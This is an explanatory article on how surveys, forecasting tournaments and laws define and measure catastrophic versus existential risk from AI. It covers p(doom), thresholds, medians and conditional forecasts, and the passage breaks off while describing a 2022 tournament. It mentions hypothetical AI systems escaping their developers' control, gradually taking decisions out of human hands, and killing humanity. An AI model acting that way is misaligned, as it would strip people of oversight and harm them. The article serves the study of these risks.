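# Catastrophic and existential risk from AI: the difference, and how surveys measure each

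## Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe: the basic terms

People who study AI risk distinguish catastrophic risk, the chance of an enormous harm such as millions of deaths, from existential risk, the chance of a loss from which humanity can never recover. Human extinction is the clearest example of an existential loss, but not the only one. Researchers have asked AI scientists, experienced forecasters and the general public about both kinds of risk, and the answers vary widely. They vary partly because people disagree about AI, but much of the variation arises because people were answering different questions.

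Two hypothetical disasters show why a single scale of harm is not enough. In a pandemic scenario, a small group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills 500 million people, about 6% of the world's population. Trade stops and several governments fall. But the survivors still have libraries, engineers and working farms, and within a century the world is as populous and rich as before. In a handover scenario, nobody dies at first. Companies and governments pass more and more decisions to AI systems, because the systems decide faster and usually better, until no parliament or court can overrule them. Humans never regain control. People may live comfortably for a very long time, but they have no say in what happens to them or their descendants.

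The pandemic is far worse by death toll, but the handover is worse when judged by whether the damage can ever be undone. Severity (how much harm is done) and permanence (whether the loss lasts for good) are separate dimensions, and a figure for one is a poor guide to the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes two catastrophes with comparable losses, one of which leaves survivors the knowledge and organisation to rebuild while the other removes both for good. Sienicki and Sienicki, who wrote the paper, would call something like the handover permanent only once every realistic means of reversing it has gone. Heavy dependence on AI is not enough by itself, because people often delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back.

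Going from mass death to extinction also requires a separate argument. Human populations live far apart and vary widely in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so to cause extinction, a disaster that destroyed the world's institutions would also have to reach the people who can live without them.

### Four definitions

- A catastrophe is a harm above a stated size, in deaths, money or reach, whether or not the world recovers.
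- Extinction is the death of all humans.
- An existential catastrophe is an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, by extinction or in some other way.
- Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe.

"Potential" means, roughly, what humanity's future could have held. Philosophers have worded the idea in several ways, and the differences matter. On these definitions, the pandemic is a catastrophe (under any threshold up to 500 million deaths) but not an existential one. The handover is an existential catastrophe, but if the threshold for a catastrophe counts only deaths, it is not a catastrophe. Under that kind of threshold, neither category contains the other, even though the everyday sense of the words suggests that every existential catastrophe is a catastrophe.

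Other writers define the terms differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for harms that allow eventual recovery, which puts extinction in a separate, more severe class. Many writers use the terms interchangeably. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an article in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and notes that people who think the concern is overblown also use the terms loosely. In response, the paper uses "existential risk" to mean primarily the risk of extinction. Similarly, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation, only for extinction by AI.

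That convention is easy to remember, but it leaves no term for the handover. An explainer written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, instead recommends writing "extinction" when that is what one means and keeping "existential" for its wider sense. This rule seems better because it preserves the distinction and has no drawbacks.

The same explainer describes a subtler mistake, which is confusing the risk with the catastrophe. Two researchers modelling pandemics that start from laboratory work assumed that each had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk", which literally means a chance of a chance. Later readers had to work out whether the researchers meant that one such pandemic in ten thousand ends in extinction, or that only a small share of pandemics carries a risk of it. They chose the first reading because any global pandemic carries at least some risk of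 extinction.

### What "p(doom)" can mean

In public debate, people mostly use "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", instead of these terms. The economist and columnist Tim Harford wrote in September 2026 that the expression had suddenly become mainstream, though he doubts that swapping such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation (Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*). The expression has no agreed meaning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Other people use it for existential catastrophe in general, for AI taking control, or for any outcome they would call disastrous.

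Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* describes a case similar to the handover. Two people state the same p(doom), but one expects AI to kill everybody, while the other expects a slow loss of power in which no one dies and everyone may live very well. Their beliefs have little in common, and preventing the outcomes they fear would probably require different measures.

People with nearly the same forecast can also give very different probabilities. In a comment under Isaac King's post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), a reader describes two people, Alice and Bob, who both think humans will very likely lose power to AI and don't worry much about AI killing everyone. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90%, counting the loss of power as doom, while Bob puts his at 5%, counting only AI killing everyone. Both conclude that they disagree by 85 percentage points, and they never discuss their actual disagreement,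 which is that Bob considers the loss of power an acceptable trade-off.

King also complains that people use p(doom) with different time frames and starting points. In his post, it can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of what human minds do), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence (a system far beyond human minds). Some people also include nuclear war and climate change. An estimate is therefore usable only if the speaker specifies the outcome, the time limit and any assumptions.

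### A probability as a degree of belief

A probability of extinction from AI is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly one person believes it will happen. A person who answers "10%" should find extinction about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag with ten red balls and ninety white ones. An insurer can base a driver's 3% chance of an accident this year on data from thousands of similar drivers, but no comparable data exist for extinction from AI. Over many judgements, an observer can check whether a person is well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the things they rated at 10% came true, but the observer cannot check a single estimate of an unprecedented event this way.

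Forecasters usually rely on a reference class, which is a set of similar past events, or on a trustworthy theory. They have both for asteroid impacts, because these are purely physical events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they republished in 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI lack either basis. In their view, we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has called a 10% estimate "not unreasonable", but he also said in the interview that Harford quotes that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

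The objection is strong against treating such a number as a measurement of the world. It is weaker against asking people for their numbers, since a survey can at least establish what its respondents believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not object to such forecasting as an academic activity. Vague words are not obviously safer than numbers, since two people who both call extinction "unlikely" may have 20% and 0.01% in mind. That difference matters when the stakes are this large. Gowers calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves, in expectation, more than eight million lives.

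### Time horizons and conditions

Harford describes research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many experts make predictions too vague to be proved wrong. Tetlock's solution was to tie each forecast to something observable, set a deadline and wait for the result. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecast, but the deadline would still matter because the same estimate of yearly risk implies very different total risks over different periods.

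In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought this more than 10% likely within the next decade. Most people don't specify both an outcome and a time horizon, as he did. Reports of his statement soon shortened the horizon. Shendruk quotes the sentence correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it.

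If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is equivalent to about 1% a year, roughly 4% over the four years to 2030, and more than 50% by 2100. But forecasters need not assume that the danger is constant. Someone who expects superintelligence well before 2060, and thinks the danger lies in the few years around its arrival, will give much the same answer for 2060 as for 2100.

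A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2100, a 20% chance of AI-caused extinction by then if superintelligence arrives, and no chance of it otherwise. Their conditional forecast of AI-caused extinction is 20%, and their unconditional forecast is 10%. Both numbers correctly describe the same view, and a headline could report either one.

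Researchers also use conditional forecasts to find out which events would change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked forecasters how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and how that probability would change if an earlier event happened. One such event was AI systems in some country freezing assets that affect at least 1% of its people for more than a year. An event like this can change the forecast without being a cause of extinction. It may be evidence that AI systems are harder to control than the forecaster had thought, or it may lower the estimate by frightening governments into acting.

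The same tool connects the pandemic with the handover. Sienicki and Sienicki split existential risk into two parts, here in slightly simpler notation:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential, given the catastrophe) + P(existential without the catastrophe)

Someone might put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10% and think that one in twenty such catastrophes would end in permanent loss, which gives an existential risk of 0.5% by that route. If the same person sees a 3% chance of something like the handover happening without a catastrophe, their total existential risk is 3.5%. A survey that asked only about mass deaths would miss the 3%, which is most of that total. Leaving the no-catastrophe term out of the calculation amounts to assuming it is zero.

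### Medians, means and who is answering

Researchers usually summarize many answers with one number, and their choice of number can change the conclusion. Suppose five people estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as 1%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 90%. The median, the middle answer when all five are put in order, is 3%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 20%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the highest answer were 10% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 4% and the median would still be 3%.

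The median can mislead too. If the person who answered 5% had answered 90% instead, the median would still be 3%, even though two in five respondents would expect extinction. The median gives the middle answer and barely reflects how extreme the others are, while a small group of respondents can account for almost all of the mean. Answers about AI risk often cluster at the low end with a long tail of high ones, so readers should look for both figures.

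Some evidence supports using the median for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reviews the short-range questions from a 2022 tournament, which covered topics such as energy costs and AI test scores and now have known answers. It reports that the group's median was more accurate than the individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, a large gain.

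That tournament, like much of the research on AI risk, compared two kinds of respondent. A domain expert is someone chosen for their knowledge of the risk being studied, here usually AI. Deciding who qualifies takes judgement. In the study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third rater helped to settle disagreements. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of very accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. The company Good Judgment Inc. awards the label officially, but researchers sometimes use it more loosely. One of the eight "superforecasters" whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted had a comparable record but no official title. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe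 the two groups as specialists and generalists.

Experts know the technology, but people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Superforecasters have a proven record, but over horizons of about two years, and extinction by 2100 is a very different kind of question. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-range forecasts, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both had underestimated the pace of AI, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the summer of 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The forecasters who were most accurate on these short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about the long-run danger than the rest.

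## How large a harm counts as a catastrophe, and how likely experts think each size is

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires deciding how large a harm counts as one, and lawmakers and survey designers have set very different thresholds. Under California's AI safety law, an incident that seriously injures 51 people is large enough. In a 2026 survey of AI experts, the highest threshold was the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The survey and tournament estimates below range from 0.01% to 70%, and a good part of that spread comes from differences in the size of the harm.

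### Thresholds in scholarship and law

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković offered a rough scale in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They counted a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe, but not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They left the thousandfold range in between vague because they saw no need for a precise cut-off at that stage.

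Legislators can't leave a zone like that, because companies need to know when a law applies to them. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in an archive of AI legislation, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it.

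The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold in almost the same words. It also explicitly excludes falls in share value from property damage. The governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both states lowered their threshold for deaths and serious injuries as they revised their legislation. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's original act used the term "critical harm" for death or serious injury to 100 or more people, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses the lower number and the term "catastrophic risk".

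A low bar is reasonable because these laws don't ban anything at the threshold. They require large developers to publish a plan for managing such risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A legislature that wants early warning should set its threshold far below the disaster it fears most. But when a company says its model poses no "catastrophic risk" under these laws, it is referring to incidents the size of a train crash, and only to some of the ways AI could cause one.

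The US Congress defined catastrophic and existential risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, but didn't give a number for either. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The bill summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) also covered events that would "destroy" civilisation, but the enacted definition doesn't include that word.

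The federal definition of existential risk is narrower than the one used here. The handover, in which nobody dies, is not an existential risk under the Act, but it might be a global catastrophic risk if losing control counts as harming civilisation. The Act also requires the government to report expert estimates of both risks over the next 30 years. Because the law sets no threshold, experts have to choose their own, and two identical estimates may refer to very different disasters.

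Two surveys published in 2026 set explicit numerical thresholds for harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks the same groups of people for forecasts. Wave 9 used one small threshold and one very large one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and used a threshold between those two.

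| Source | Term | Deaths | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10,000 too few, 10 million enough | $10 billion too little, $10 trillion enough | Vague in between |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | or more than $1 billion in property | Single incident, listed kinds of AI behaviour |
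| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Same, and lost share value does not count |
| US Act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | No number | No number | Significant harm or setback to civilisation, worldwide |
| US Act of 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction | None | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller question | Major harm event | At least 50 | or $100 billion | AI-driven, by the end of 2050 |
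| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million | or more than $100 billion | or civilisation-scale intangible harm, within five years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, larger question | Global catastrophe | More than 10% of people alive | None | Within a five-year period |

The threshold in LEAP's larger question is 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people in a world population of about 8.2 billion. That is about 800 times the million deaths in the study by Saeri and colleagues, and about 16 million times the 50 deaths in LEAP's smaller question. The pandemic from the previous section, with its 500 million deaths, falls short of this threshold but exceeds every other numerical threshold in the table.

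The period over which deaths are counted also matters. California counts deaths from a single incident, while LEAP counts deaths within five years. *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, by seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, considers disasters that kill more than a million people in a single year. A famine that killed 300,000 people a year would pass a million deaths within five years, but not in any single year.

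### What "or" does to a threshold

Under most of these thresholds, a harm counts as a catastrophe if it kills enough people or costs enough money. If an expert gives a probability for such a harm, their probability of mass death could be anywhere from zero up to that figure, because the figure also includes harms that qualify only by their financial cost.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI causes $100 billion in losses within five years and a 1% chance that it kills a million people. They also expect any disaster that deadly to cost at least $100 billion. Their answer to the compound question, which asks whether either outcome will happen, is therefore 20%. Reporting that as the chance of a million deaths would give a figure 20 times the forecaster's estimate.

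A cost threshold widens a definition of catastrophe more when it is low relative to the death threshold. Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives a rough way to compare definitions. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures give $1 million per death at both ends of their scale, and California's give $20 million per person killed or injured. LEAP's smaller question and the survey by Saeri and colleagues both use $100 billion, but LEAP pairs it with 50 deaths and Saeri and colleagues pair it with a million. LEAP's ratio is therefore $2 billion per death, so a disaster will usually reach the death threshold long before the cost threshold. The ratio in the Saeri survey is only $100,000 per death, so an event can easily reach the cost threshold while killing nobody.

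It also matters which losses count. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of questions on the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, includes one about an AI disaster that kills a million people or does $1 trillion in damage before 2070. A reader pointed out that the sudden popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had moved technology shares by about $1 trillion, and asked whether that would count. The reply was that this question and one other do not explicitly exclude it, although their writers probably meant something more direct. New York's rule about share values removes this ambiguity.

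Lost wages raise the same problem. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes an expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues who called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. If AI put 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the loss would be $10 million, which is in the middle of the study's five levels of harm, even if the rest of society came out ahead. If two million such workers lost a year's pay, the loss would reach the $100 billion needed for the top level. Job losses on that scale would be a serious social problem, but few people picture them when they read the word "catastrophic".

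News coverage can leave out some of the kinds of harm that the study counts as catastrophic. The press release from the University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, mentions a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), however, opens by putting the odds at one in five that AI will acquire the capabilities of dangerous weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The one in five matches the study's figures for its two most dangerous categories, but those figures cover deaths, money or intangible harm. The experts never gave a separate probability for millions of deaths.

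### LEAP Wave 9: fifty deaths and a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 9 between 19 May and 10 June 2026, with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the US public. The public group consists largely of people who had been unusually engaged in earlier research, and their answers were reweighted to match the US population.

The institute also asked about a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Here the superforecasters gave the higher figure, perhaps because they don't consider an event of this size by 2050 extreme.

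Assuming such an event happens at all, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall probability of roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though a product of medians is only an approximation. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

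In the larger question, a global catastrophe means the death, within five years, of more than one in ten of those alive at the outset. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament used the same threshold. For Wave 9, forecasters gave probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe of this size under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

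| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, although both probabilities are small.

Both columns are conditional forecasts, so the experts' overall estimate depends on how likely they think each scenario is. Someone who accepts both medians for 2100, and sees a one-in-four chance of rapid progress and slow progress otherwise, has an overall estimate of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. A headline with the 10% in it would need to mention the condition. (LEAP's scenario questions also have critics, including readers of the institute's earlier post *Introducing LEAP* who objected to how it had reported one of them.)

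In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and lead to protective rules first. For these forecasters, the two LEAP questions are connected, because an early event that kills 50 people could make one that kills 820 million less likely.

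#### AI's share of the total

The institute also asked about a global catastrophe of the same size from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. To measure how much of the risk respondents attribute to AI, the institute divided each respondent's AI figure by their figure for all causes. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

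Calculating each expert's ratio and then taking the median is better than dividing one median by the other. Suppose one expert gives AI 1% out of a total of 2%, another gives 4% out of 20%, and a third gives 10% out of 11%. Their shares are 50%, 20% and 91%, so the median share is 50%. Dividing the median AI figure (4%) by the median total (11%) would give 36%, which isn't close to any of the three experts' shares. In Wave 9, both methods happen to give two-thirds for the rapid scenario, where the medians are 10% and 15%.

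AI's share of catastrophic risk doesn't measure how high the risk is. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 0.2% and all catastrophes at 0.3% also attributes two-thirds of the danger to AI. In the slow scenario, if the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else. The remainder in the rapid scenario is also 5 points. These are rough calculations from medians, but they are consistent with experts thinking that rapid progress adds danger from AI and leaves other dangers about the same.

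The share also depends on what "AI-related" covers. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus, a forecaster could call the resulting pandemic an AI catastrophe, a biological one, or both. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share rejected that premise and considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. Part of the difference is therefore about how to classify a disaster, since two people could agree on the chance of an AI-designed virus and still report different shares. The institute's introduction uses the phrase "directly caused by AI", which is narrower than the "AI-related" in its results.

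The report on Wave 9 contains no question about extinction. Its largest threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, and the two-thirds figure is AI's share of catastrophes of that size. AI's share of extinction risk could be quite different. An expert might think that a nuclear war could easily kill 10% of humanity but would almost certainly leave survivors, while an AI system trying to kill everyone would not stop at 10%. That expert would give AI a much larger share of extinction risk than of catastrophic risk.

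### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others said, and answer again. In September 2025, participants gave ratings and could explain them. In October, they received charts of everyone's answers along with the anonymous explanations, and could change their own answers. The November round repeated this process. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

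The repetition is meant to remove disagreement that comes from misunderstanding a definition, and to let people learn from arguments they hadn't considered. Anonymity is meant to keep them from deferring to famous colleagues, but they can still move towards the average once they have seen it. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who have never seen each other's answers.

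The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue and range from toxic content and fraud to misaligned AI (systems that act against human goals). Experts rated only the risks they said they had expertise in. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A rubric described each level in ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, environmental damage, democratic norms and privacy.

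For physical harm, the rubric's top level means more than a million deaths "or existential threat to humanity". For financial loss, it runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion and is described as "economic collapse to global economic collapse", although $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. For democratic norms, it means the collapse of democracy worldwide or authoritarian lock-in, and for privacy it includes a total surveillance state.

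Experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The two highest were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The mean was 18.0% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between AI developers, and 12.8% for false information.

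Mitigation lowered the estimates for all 24 risks and roughly halved some of the highest, but none fell below 5%. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and concentration of power (11%). The estimate for misaligned AI fell to 9%, and the estimate for competition between developers fell to 7%.

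It's hard to say how much of the fall reflects experts' confidence in safety policies. The researchers kept their description of the mitigations short to avoid steering people with specific numbers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that a risk with a high starting probability has further to fall.

#### How far the Delphi figures can be trusted

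Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric's main weakness is that its anchors (the examples that fix each level) may not be equivalent across areas. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, rather than one million. Experts may also have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, perhaps because financial losses are easy to quantify. Small changes to the anchors, they add, could move individual risks across the 10% line.

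In a trial with six experts, the Delphi rubric set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion after finding that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The level below still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level. Losses may reach the new threshold before long too. LEAP's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Not all of that crime will involve AI, and most of the cases will be small, but the rubric doesn't require the $100 billion to come from one event or within one year.

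A comparison with LEAP suggests that something other than mass death is raising the Delphi numbers. Any single AI disaster that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also satisfy LEAP's smaller question, so LEAP's probability for that question should be at least as high as the Delphi panel's. Yet LEAP's medians imply roughly 15% by 2031, while the Delphi panel gave more than 20% by 2030 to each of two of its 24 risks. Gradual harm and intangible harm, which LEAP's question doesn't count, could each explain some of the difference.

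Who answered and how the researchers combined the answers could explain more of the difference. Participants qualified through experience in AI risk, some volunteered through a public form, and all of them rated the areas they had chosen to work in. Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than AI experts in general. They also report means, whereas the LEAP figures are medians, and they found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level. When answers vary this much, a few high ones can raise the mean substantially. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm. If 30 of them had answered 2% and the other four 85%, the mean would be about 12%, which is the study's figure for this risk with mitigation. We don't know whether the answers looked like this, but the mean alone can't rule it out.

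Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one figure as if they were independent, because they never asked for a joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both of the risks at the top of the list. If all the catastrophes were the same few events under different labels, the combined figure could be close to the largest single one, about 21%.

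Saeri and colleagues say their estimates agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard, since an estimate of 20% would agree with one of 2%. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave far lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to the definition of a catastrophe, since those tournaments required about 800 million deaths.

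### Nuclear war as a yardstick

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, described both the size of the harm and its likelihood in words rather than numbers. In 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. Thirty-six per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

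The 36% figure is the share of researchers who found such a catastrophe plausible, not an estimate of its probability, though people sometimes cite it next to such estimates. A person can find something plausible at 1% or at 50%, so the result would still have been 36% if everyone who agreed had a probability of 2% in mind.

The comparison to nuclear war is vivid but inexact. A respondent who thinks only of the explosions has a much smaller death toll in mind than one who also expects years of famine, and people disagree about whether civilisation would recover. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a milder comparison. The 36% is therefore a poor measure of how many NLP researchers were worried about large-scale harm from AI, since some who were worried must have said no.

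### Why a threshold does not measure existential risk

LEAP's question about the larger catastrophe also limits how likely forecasters can consider one existential risk, sudden extinction. If AI killed everyone within five years, it would also have killed more than 10% of humanity, so a consistent forecaster can't think sudden extinction is more likely than the catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave the catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100, so that expert's estimate for sudden extinction by AI should be at most 10%. It could be just below that or a thousand times smaller.

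There is no such limit for existential catastrophe as a whole, because LEAP's question doesn't count the handover, which involves no deaths. A Wave 9 question about democracy came closest to measuring this kind of loss. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently authoritarian on the index the institute used. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest will be authoritarian by 2040. But a country that turns authoritarian by 2040 may be democratic again by 2060, and nobody asked the forecasters whether the change would last.

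Calculating existential risk with the formula in the previous section requires both the probability of a catastrophe and the chance that it ends in permanent loss. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, all of it through mass death, a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and an 80% chance of an event that kills at least 50 people. Then one in ten of the larger catastrophes ends in permanent loss, compared with one in eighty of the events that meet the lower threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the "catastrophic risk" from 10% to 80% but leaves the existential risk at 1%. Neither LEAP nor the Delphi study included a question about how often a catastrophe of the stated size would end in permanent loss.

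The Delphi study has almost the opposite problem, because its top level groups outcomes that could be existential, such as authoritarian lock-in and threats to humanity's existence, with a loss of $100 billion. The 18% for concentration of power might therefore mostly reflect fear of permanent tyranny, or mostly an expectation of large economic losses that society could recover from within a few years.

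## Catastrophe and extinction asked side by side

LEAP and the Delphi study leave open how often a catastrophe would end in permanent loss. Researchers can partly answer this by asking the same people about mass death and about extinction. Comparing the answers shows how much less likely forecasters think extinction is than the death of a tenth of humanity, though it doesn't cover the handover.

### A conference questionnaire in 2008

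In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire. For eight kinds of disaster, they guessed the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median guesses, including these five:

| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million | At least 1 billion | Everyone |
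|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

AI was the only one of the eight risks for which respondents thought extinction was as likely as a billion deaths. If we take their estimates at face value, they thought a superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone else, whereas a natural pandemic that killed as many would lead to extinction one time in a hundred. They were almost certain that wars would kill another million people, but they rated extinction by war slightly less likely than extinction by AI.

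The wording of the question may partly explain the two 5% figures. It covered only deaths caused by superintelligent AI, so a virus that terrorists designed with help from a weaker system presumably belonged under engineered pandemics. Excluding lesser AI disasters leaves those that are more likely to kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. For instance, they left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero.

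### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was far more thorough. It had 169 participants. The institute's summary of the AI results, co-written with Rose Hadshar, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two totals were probably swapped. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and "AI experts" below refers to this group.

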